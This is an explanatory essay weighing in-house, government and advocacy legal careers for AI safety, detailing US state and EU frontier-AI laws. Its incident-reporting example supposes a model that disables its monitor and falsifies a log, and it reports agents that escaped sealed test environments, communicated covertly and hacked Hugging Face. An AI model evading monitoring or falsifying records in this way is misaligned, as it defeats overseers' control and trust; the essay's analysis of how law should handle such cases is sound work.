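# Whether lawyers concerned about AI safety should work for developers, regulators or advocates

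## The three kinds of employer and the laws that created the jobs

A lawyer who wants to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can work for a company that builds it, a public body that writes or enforces rules for such companies, or an organisation that presses both from outside. These risks include AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out cyberattacks without human direction, or escapes its makers' control. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on the most capable general-purpose models, and these laws create legal work for all three kinds of employer. Companies have to write safety documents and report incidents, officials have to read what companies submit, and outside organisations can compare companies' published promises with their conduct.

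A litigator ten years into practice might have three job offers, each from people who believe theirs is the job that does the most good for safety. The first is from the legal department of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) or Anthropic (which makes Claude). The recruiter argues that the important decisions are made inside the company and that a cautious lawyer should take part in them. The second is from a state attorney general's office, which argues that companies behave differently when somebody can take them to court. The third is from the director of a small nonprofit, who argues that neither companies nor agencies do much until someone pressures them.

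### What the work consists of

A lawyer in a company's legal department is in-house counsel, an employee whose only client is the company. Outside law firms' advice to these departments gives a fair picture of the daily work. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine advises legal and compliance teams to establish whether New York's law covers them, prepare the safety documents it requires, and keep unredacted copies for five years. The firm also advises having a procedure to distinguish an ordinary software bug from a reportable safety incident before a 72-hour deadline runs out. It suggests that large developers consider asking the state to accept risk summaries less often than every three months. Such a request is lawful and may reduce paperwork for both the company and the regulator, but it also means that the regulator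 hears less. A lawyer who goes in-house to work on AI safety can expect tasks like these alongside the work that drew them there.

The job can also extend well beyond legal advice. Dawn Maruna is an in-house lawyer at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company rather than a frontier developer. At a symposium covered in Vanderbilt Law School's *Navigating Different Paths to Legal Careers in AI and Technology Policy*, she explained that the company's privacy team leads its AI governance, including the committee and its charter, staff training and risk assessment. Outside law firms do some of the same work for many clients, but their lawyers have less say in any one company.

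On the government side, New York divides the work between two offices. One is DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Its first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT registers developers, receives their incident reports, writes regulations and recommends changes to the law. The statute that created these jobs also funds them by charging large developers a levy to cover DIGIT's running costs.

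The other office belongs to the state's attorney general, Letitia James, who announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that hiring was under way. The unit will lead enforcement of the frontier AI law, but StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) also lists enforcement of laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal users, on chatbot features that may harm children, and on fake intimate images. James's *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026) adds data privacy and digital scams, so a lawyer who joins to prevent catastrophes may spend much of the year on fraud.

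In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, while the Attorney General receives disclosures from employees and is the only official who can sue for penalties under the state's frontier law. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so its lawyers can compare a developer's public statements about safety with its conduct. The European Commission's AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models. Its lawyers interpret the EU's AI Act, request documents from companies and prepare enforcement decisions.

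Advocates' daily work varies the most. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is a nonprofit that uses lawsuits and other legal tools to press for safer technology. Encode AI, which began as a youth campaign, focuses more on legislation, and an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists it as one of the bill's three sponsors. A lawyer in such a group might draft statutory language and a complaint to an attorney general on the same day. Advocates also include lawyers at claimants' firms, who represent people suing for harm. Legal think tanks are harder to classify because some work with several sides. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), for example, advises both policymakers and industry, and its former fellows work in the US government, the EU AI Office and AI companies.

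### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) follows on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version copies much of California's wording. The EU rules are older and broader than either state's law.

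| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | Over $500 million in the previous year | Over $500 million in the previous year | None |
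| Safety framework | Public | Public | Goes to the AI Office, under a voluntary code |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Whistleblower protection | Specific protection for some safety staff | None in the Act | EU Whistleblower Directive |

The "operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model, and both states also count those used in any later fine-tuning. Both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control.

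Neither state sets a standard for how safe a model has to be. Under the California text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then applies, how it guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The company chooses the thresholds and precautions, but it breaks the law if it then violates its own framework. The person who drafts the framework therefore has real influence, because vague wording commits the company to very little and precise wording can end up as evidence in court. New York's version, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is slightly more demanding on this point, because the developer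 must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California's wording is how it "approaches" them.

Every frontier developer must also publish a short report when it releases a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and every three months they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. A California developer can set a different reasonable schedule by written notice, while a New York developer needs the office's agreement. Public-records laws in both states exempt the confidential summaries and the incident reports, so a government lawyer reads material that an advocate cannot get through a records request. The public will get anonymised annual reports on incidents, which begin in California by 1 January 2027, as National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains, and in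 New York a year later.

The rules on incidents leave a good deal to judgement. Spangler mentions several cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Both states count theft of model weights, or loss of control over a model, as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, but a single break-in would rarely cause harm on that scale. A break-in that hurt nobody would therefore usually count only if the model used deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

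In California, a developer's in-house counsel has 15 days from discovery to decide whether an agent deceived anyone or merely used access that had been left open. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the danger to life is imminent. A lawyer at DIGIT, New York's agency, could reduce the uncertainty by writing a regulation. California did not give its own agency such broad power to do this. An advocate could also submit a report, since both states must accept them from the public.

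The two states differ most on whistleblower protection. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Critics consider the SB 53 protection far too narrow, and San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* found that lawmakers weakened it and several other provisions before the governor signed the bill. Large developers must still run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

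The RAISE Act has no equivalent. Legislators removed one from an early draft, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats the gap as one of the main differences between the two laws. New York's general labour law still protects employees who report legal violations or serious dangers to the public, and James's office has advertised a portal for technology workers to make such reports.

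The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers more companies, because its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one and it doesn't exempt companies with small revenue. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, sets out these duties in more detail. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework, but they publish a summary only if that helps to assess or reduce risk. Their deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine providers of these models.

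Several of these rules may soon change. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) refers to a new law, from the same month, under which the state will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety. In the order, Governor Gavin Newsom also told state agencies to draft further rules. These include a "kill switch" requirement like the one he vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards.

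A presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override some of them. StateScoop reported that the bill was still a discussion draft in mid-November 2026. A lawyer who joins a state AI unit therefore takes some risk that the courts or Congress will block the state's law.

### Four legal terms

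A lawyer's *client* is the person or organisation whose lawful aims the lawyer serves. In-house counsel's client is the company, not the executives who give instructions. Government lawyers usually act for an agency or the state, and an advocate may act for an injured person or a nonprofit.

*Confidentiality* is the duty not to reveal information about a client's affairs, with narrow exceptions, and it continues after the lawyer leaves the job. *Privilege* is a rule of evidence that generally prevents courts and opponents from forcing disclosure of private communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. It belongs to the client, who can give it up. A *conflict of interest* exists when a duty to someone else, or a personal interest, may weaken the lawyer's work for a client. A lawyer who has advised Anthropic on an incident cannot simply join a lawsuit against Anthropic over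 the same incident.

### What counts as good for safety

"Most good for safety" here means the largest reduction in the chance or scale of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, compared with what would have happened if the lawyer had taken one of the other jobs. The state laws' figures of 50 people and $1 billion are a convenient minimum for catastrophic harm, though many people in the field worry about far worse outcomes.

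Which job suits a lawyer depends partly on which risks worry them most. Someone who mainly fears what developers do with unreleased models has reason to work inside a company, or at an office that receives the confidential summaries. Someone worried mainly about chatbots harming children could work for a state attorney general, who already has laws to enforce. A lawyer who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast will find little in SB 53 or the RAISE Act that could slow it down, and may prefer to campaign for something stronger. Radzaj (2026), a barrister, leans toward campaigning in *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, arguing that political will is now scarcer than research and that lawyers know how to build it. Radzaj also lists autonomous weapons, surveillance and labour rights among the problems that might draw a lawyer in.

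Lawyers who agree about the risks of AI may still disagree about which employer to choose. Those who favour working for a developer believe that legal advice changes what executives decide. Sceptics expect it mostly to make those decisions easier to defend, and suspect that the lawyer will come to share the employer's view of the risks. One objection to government work is that some lawyers leave for the companies they used to police, and one objection to advocacy is that advocates see the least of what happens inside a developer. Lawyers also disagree about how far professional duty allows their conscience to limit what they do for a client. The litigator with three offers would also want to know whether the choice can be reversed later, and whether somebody just as good would take the job anyway.

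## The case for working inside a developer

Regulators see only a few of the decisions that determine how safe a frontier model is. Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a developer doesn't need permission to train a model, give it to its own staff or release it to the public. It may publish its safety report on a new model as late as the day of release. By then, people inside the company have chosen the tests, decided which results would justify a delay and judged whether the precautions are good enough. The case for in-house work is that a cautious lawyer should be present when the company makes these decisions.

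The vagueness of the new laws strengthens this case. SB 53 uses terms such as "deceptive techniques" without defining them, and until a court or an agency interprets them, each developer works from its own lawyers' reading. In-house counsel can also object to a release plan while it is still a draft and easy to change, whereas an enforcement lawyer usually hears about the plan after the release.

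*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, similarly suggests that staff who write safety policies may do better work inside a company because they have access to the people and systems that the policies cover. Good policies may also spread to other companies. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy", published in 2023, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar ones over the following year. A lawyer who improves one company's framework might therefore affect its competitors too.

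### What an in-house AI lawyer writes

Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation, US* advertises a job for a lawyer who will "own" documents from start to finish, including the company's published safety and transparency frameworks, model documentation and incident reports. The lawyer will also answer regulators' requests for information and help draft comments on proposed rules. Experience with SB 53 is an advantage. Separate teams handle lawsuits and investigations, so a litigator would need to show experience of advising a technology business on new regulation.

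OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* describes a broader job with less emphasis on catastrophic risk. It covers the EU's AI Act and British and European laws on online platforms, but doesn't mention SB 53. The lawyer designs compliance programmes and writes "escalation paths", which set out who must be told about a problem and when. OpenAI wants these documents to let its teams "move quickly while managing risk responsibly". Someone in this job could spend much of the week on harmful content posted by users.

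Mehta (2026), in *Redefining the In-House Role in the AI Era*, interviewed Aparna Sridhar, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, who has a team of about a dozen lawyers. Sridhar said the company had been "very open to thoughtful regulation", even when it might bring more compliance work or a greater risk of enforcement. The team had become more comfortable proposing policies instead of only reacting to them. Sridhar would rather regulators make a disagreeable decision based on accurate facts than any decision based on a misunderstanding, and tries to make clear when the company is explaining facts and when it is arguing for an outcome.

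The interview appeared on Law.com in June 2026 as sponsored content, and Mehta is a partner at WilmerHale, one of Anthropic's outside law firms. Mehta didn't ask for an example of a release the legal team had delayed or a rule the company had opposed. 80,000 Hours also sees a possible conflict of interest when a developer's staff work on policy, since the developer is helping to shape the rules for itself and its competitors.

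### An incident report, step by step

Suppose a large developer gives an unreleased model programming tasks in a sealed test environment. On 1 March an engineer reads the logs and finds that the model switched off a monitoring program, then wrote a false log entry to make it look as if the program was still running. The model hurt nobody and sent nothing out of the test environment. On 9 March the safety team confirms what happened and asks counsel whether the company has to tell the state.

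Counsel first checks how much computing power was used to train the model. If training took 10²⁶ operations or fewer, SB 53 encourages a report but doesn't require one. This model took more. Since it caused no harm, its behavior can only count as a "critical safety incident" under the Act's wording on deception of the developer, which competent lawyers could read very differently.

| Question | Permissive reading | Cautious reading |
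|---|---|---|
| Did the model use deceptive techniques? | It was clearing an obstacle to its task and had no aim of misleading anyone | A false log entry is deceptive, whatever led the model to write it |
| Does the exception for evaluations apply? | The company was testing the model under controlled conditions | The exception covers tests designed to elicit this behaviour, and this one measured programming skill |
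| Did the behaviour show a materially increased catastrophic risk? | The model had no access to anything dangerous | Staff already use the model on real systems, and the company relies on the same monitoring there |
| When did the company discover the incident? | When counsel decided that it qualified | When the engineer read the logs |

The cautious lawyer has the better argument about the exception, because the Act limits it to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". Catastrophic risk is harder to judge. A lawyer could honestly doubt that one false log entry shows a material increase in the risk of a disaster on the scale the Act covers.

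The 15-day deadline runs from the date of discovery. If counsel finishes the analysis on 20 March, the deadline is 4 April under the permissive reading, but under the cautious reading it is 16 March and would already have passed. A cautious lawyer would therefore report by 16 March with whatever the company knows, since the Act lets developers amend a report later. The 24-hour deadline would matter only in a more dangerous case, for example if the model had gained access to hospital equipment.

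The report can be very short. The state's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A permissive lawyer might write that the model "interacted unexpectedly with logging software", while a cautious one would write that it disabled its monitor and falsified the log. The vaguer wording carries some legal risk because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

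SB 53 doesn't specify who must sign a report of a critical safety incident. However, a large developer's framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to these incidents, and counsel can use it to decide in advance who signs. For instance, the framework could require the head of safety to sign every report and engineers to tell counsel about possible incidents within a day.

If counsel decides that the incident doesn't qualify, the state will probably never learn of it unless an employee speaks up. The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the fine alone gives executives little reason to err on the side of reporting. This is the best argument for having a safety-minded lawyer inside the company, because outsiders can't challenge a decision not to report if they never learn of it. However, counsel only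 gives advice, and executives may not follow it.

### How a framework becomes binding

Several large developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to. At the time, a company that broke its framework faced little legal risk beyond a possible claim that it had deceived the public. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its framework risks the same maximum penalty as one that fails to report an incident.

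Suppose a company's framework says that it will not release a model with dangerous biological knowledge until two outside evaluators have tested the model's safeguards. SB 53 only requires the company to describe its approach to outside assessment, not to use any outside evaluators. But once the company has published that commitment, it breaks the law if it releases such a model after only one evaluator has tested the safeguards. If the framework had said that the company "may seek outside input where appropriate", the Attorney General would have almost nothing to enforce.

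The company can still change its mind. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but the Act doesn't require it to do so before acting on the change. A developer could therefore drop the second evaluator, release the model, and publish the change and its justification three weeks later.

Penalties for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer concerned only with protecting the company from liability will often recommend vaguer wording. One who also cares about safety can push for precise wording, perhaps by arguing that regulators and customers will trust it more, but the company makes the final choice.

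### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic went to court over limits on the use of its models. SB 53 could not have required those limits, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using a version of Claude under a policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The prohibition existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model.

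In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent months exchanging draft contract language with a senior defence official. At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier from defence contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage.

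Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the statute. The department was free to choose another supplier, but its conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and the department kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

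The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had already criticised Hegseth's decision at a hearing in May. Thayer (2026) took a view similar to the majority's in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objecting to Lin's decision on the ground that the military faces uncertainty when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

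On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

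Supporters of in-house work can point out that Anthropic's lawyers served their client while defending limits on dangerous uses. Sceptics can reply that the company's leaders chose those limits, and that equally good lawyers would have helped a different company remove them. Outside lawyers also did much of the courtroom work, since WilmerHale lawyers are named on Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). The dispute is better evidence that lawyers should choose their employer carefully than that in-house lawyers change an employer's goals.

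### Whether legal work speeds up dangerous development

Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, so the lawyers who defended its limits were also defending its revenue. The main objection to working in-house is that much of the work that keeps a developer out of trouble also helps it raise money, sell products and train larger models, which leaves everyone less time to make those models safe.

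80,000 Hours considers the objection very powerful. It thinks that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier developers speed up progress towards systems that could cause a catastrophe. It advises against general business roles such as sales, fundraising and operations, unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders. It makes an exception for jobs aimed directly at catastrophic risk, including some safety research, information security and designing policies for releasing models safely. It does not list lawyers in either group. 80,000 Hours last revised the review substantially in August 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law, so the review could not cover the legal jobs that the Act has created.

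The job advertisements suggest that some lawyers belong in each group. Anthropic's *Frontier Counsel* would advise researchers on which data they may use to train models, and would also advise the team that runs the company's computing infrastructure. The lawyer may also help the teams that study alignment or probe models for weaknesses, but most of the job is clearing legal obstacles to building the next model. The regulatory counsel's job is much closer to the policy work that 80,000 Hours recommends.

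Some opponents of frontier development reject even safety jobs at developers. They argue that most safety work either makes the next model more useful or gives the company an excuse to keep going, and that no new recruit can make a company act against its commercial incentives. Safety frameworks are open to the same criticism, because a developer can show a well-drafted one to legislators who are considering stricter rules, even if it would never stop a release that the company wanted.

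In reply to the wider objection, 80,000 Hours argues that jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk probably speed up development less than other jobs do, and that some may slow it down. It adds that a delay now could lead to faster and more dangerous progress later, because computing power would keep accumulating in the meantime. It also argues that if an unusually responsible company stays ahead, less careful ones may have less opportunity to cause harm. This last argument depends on the leading company being more responsible than its rivals, and 80,000 Hours warns that commercial pressure makes companies behave more alike. It also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

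The reply about jobs aimed at catastrophic risk is the most useful to a lawyer, because an applicant can find out what the work involves before accepting. The lawyer could ask whether counsel sees the original test logs or only a summary, who can overrule counsel's advice to report an incident, and how much of the week is spent on product launches. 80,000 Hours advises against joining mainly in the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions. Someone hired to write the safety framework has a stronger reason to join, provided the job doesn't change, but 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to applicants for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk.

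## The case for writing and enforcing rules in government

A regulation binds every developer it covers, including those whose lawyers would have advised against making the same commitment voluntarily. If an in-house lawyer persuades a developer to promise two outside evaluations, the promise binds only that company, and only until it changes its framework. Being careful also puts a company at less of a competitive disadvantage when its competitors have to meet the same requirement. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so a developer in San Francisco could avoid it only by keeping its models out of the state.

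Government lawyers can also demand documents and sworn testimony before deciding whether to bring a case. An advocate usually has to file a lawsuit and reach the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its existing powers to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that Anthropic thought the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

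Some of the most important evidence concerns models that the public never sees. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. New York may share the confidential summaries it receives about internal use with other governments. Narayan suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. A lawyer in one state's office could then help inform regulators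 across the country.

### New York's offices before the law takes effect

In September, Governor Hochul announced Marc Gilman's appointment as deputy director of DIGIT but did not name a director. WRFA reported in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) that Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the RAISE Act and that more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes, and large developers must register by 1 January. News coverage of the office that autumn described hiring and registration, but no proposed rules.

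A lawyer who joins at this stage would help make decisions that later colleagues inherit. The Act leaves DIGIT to design the registration form and the incident reporting system, and to rule on requests to report less often on internal risks. If DIGIT grants the first such request without asking for anything in return, the next developer's lawyers will expect the same. DIGIT must also consider sending incident reports to the attorney general, and its first lawyers will work out which ones to send.

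The job may cover more than frontier models. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes an office meant to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws in general. The attorney general's ASSET Unit has a similarly broad remit. StateScoop reported that the unit will propose policies and lend technical expertise to other investigators, and that its leader, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division.

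Reuters reported in February 2026 that California's Attorney General was building an AI oversight programme. Few other states have anything comparable. StateScoop cites a survey of state technology officials in which 56% had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The survey covered managing AI across state government, not policing developers, but it suggests that an office with its own funding is unusual.

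### How a term in the Act becomes a rule

The RAISE Act lets DIGIT adopt the regulations it needs to carry out the law. When Hochul signed the original bill, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The amended version still leaves some important terms undefined, including "deceptive techniques", which helps determine whether a developer must report a model's false log entry. The following hypothetical example shows how a DIGIT lawyer could define the term.

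The drafter would have to decide whether deception requires intent. If the definition covered only models that intend to mislead, developers could argue that software has no intentions, and few incidents would qualify. A definition based on effects would cover any action that gives the developer a false picture of what the model is doing. That would include the false log entry, but also some ordinary errors, such as a model reporting that it has run a test when it hasn't. However, the statute would screen out most of these errors, because the deception must also subvert the developer's controls or monitoring and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A drafter could therefore choose the broad definition and add examples of what does and doesn't qualify.

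The Hugging Face break-in would be a harder example to write. The agents got round their isolation, but if they used a channel that the testers had overlooked, they may not have deceived anyone. The exemption for evaluations is also hard to apply, because OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills, which is not obviously the same as testing whether they would escape. A rule could settle whether secret communication between agents counts as deception and how closely a test has to match the behaviour for the exemption to apply.

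DIGIT can't rewrite the statute, so it could not drop the requirement of increased catastrophic risk. But the Act separately allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A drafter could use this power to require a short "near-miss" report when a model escapes without hurting anyone. Developers might object that one of the Act's examples, "post-critical safety incident information", implies that a critical incident has already happened. The drafter could reply that the words "including but not limited to" come before the examples. The drafter would also be wise to describe the near-miss report as a document that developers must "transmit", since the Act's penalty clause uses that word.

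Under New York's general rulemaking procedure, DIGIT would publish the proposal with an analysis of its costs and benefits and accept comments for at least 60 days. Developers would almost certainly respond. In Colorado, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, technology, banking and other business groups pressed the attorney general to revisit proposed AI rules, complaining that the rules might conflict with existing laws and that the timetable was tight. The New York drafter would have to publish a response to the comments, and any substantial change to the text would require another 45 days of comments. Once the rule was final, opponents could ask a state court to strike it down as irrational or beyond the office's powers, so the drafter has to explain the rule with a judge in mind.

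Comments on a proposed rule can change it in ways that few outsiders notice. In September 2016 the Department of Financial Services proposed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, including a duty to report some breaches within 72 hours of learning of them. In the final version, which took effect in March 2017, the 72 hours began when the company determined that a reportable event had occurred, so company lawyers had more time to investigate first. The RAISE Act's "reasonable belief" test closes part of this gap, and DIGIT could go further by specifying whether an engineer's knowledge counts or only counsel's.

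A careful lawyer could also help fix mistakes in the law. The amending bill on the New York State Senate website exempts reports on internal risks from public-records requests, but cites the section on safety frameworks instead of the one requiring companies to send the reports. The registration section, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), penalises anyone who operates an unregistered "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. DIGIT could define the term by regulation and recommend that legislators correct the cross-reference.

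Amending the statute could have much larger effects than any regulation. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would require independent audits, give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models, and potentially limit the computing resources they use. A lawyer who thinks the industry is moving too fast might find the proposal a better reason to work in government than anything in the present Act.

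### From a complaint to a settlement

A single employee's report can start an enforcement case. For example, a large developer might promise in its framework to have two outside evaluators test a model before release, then use only one. In February 2027, an employee could report this through the attorney general's portal, which, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), accepts anonymous complaints.

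An ASSET lawyer would first compare the complaint with the framework in force on the day of the release. The lawyer would also check the company's revenue, because the Act requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents but allows the attorney general to seek penalties only from large ones. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but risk no penalty under that clause.

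If the complaint looked credible, the lawyer would tell the company to preserve its records and then subpoena the evaluators' contracts, the test results and the messages in which executives approved the release. New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general issue such subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent illegality in business, which includes unlawful conduct that affects more than one person. The company could ask a judge to narrow the subpoena. It could withhold its lawyers' advice as privileged, but not the test results just because a lawyer had read them.

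The ASSET lawyer could then question executives under oath about who decided to go ahead with one evaluator, and whether anyone objected. Their answers would affect the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was. Acting in good faith would not excuse the company, because the Act's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not breaches of a framework.

Both sides would have reasons to settle. The company would want to avoid a trial and an admission of wrongdoing. The state would want changes that a penalty can't bring about, such as a second evaluation of the model already on the market, and it might also ask for advance notice of any change to the framework, which the Act doesn't require. New York law allows the attorney general to accept a written promise, known as an assurance of discontinuance, instead of suing. If the company later broke the promise, a court would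 treat the breach as initial proof that it had violated the underlying law.

If the talks failed, the attorney general would have to decide whether to sue. Nobody else could sue under the RAISE Act, because legislators ruled out private lawsuits over violations. This is a strong argument for working in the attorney general's office, because no one else can bring a RAISE Act case that its staff have missed or dropped, whereas the state may still catch the mistake when a company's lawyers give bad advice.

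### Whether the penalties are large enough

The most obvious objection to enforcement work is that frontier developers can easily afford the penalties. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, which is roughly $95,000 a minute.

| Violation | Maximum penalty | Time in which OpenAI takes in that much revenue |
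|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53, or a first violation of the RAISE Act | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| Each later violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | About 32 minutes |
| Operating in New York for a year without registering | $365,000, plus the unpaid levy | About 4 minutes |
| Breach of the EU's rules on general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | About 11 days |

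Even a developer that failed to send New York four quarterly summaries and two incident reports would owe at most $16 million, which is less than three hours of OpenAI's revenue. A company that expected to earn more than that by releasing a model one day earlier would have little financial reason to wait.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Its AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, and the Commission can require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It could fine a company with OpenAI's revenue up to about $1.5 billion. The Commission is therefore the best place to work for someone who cares most about the strength of the sanctions, but it normally recruits only EU citizens, so most American lawyers can't apply.

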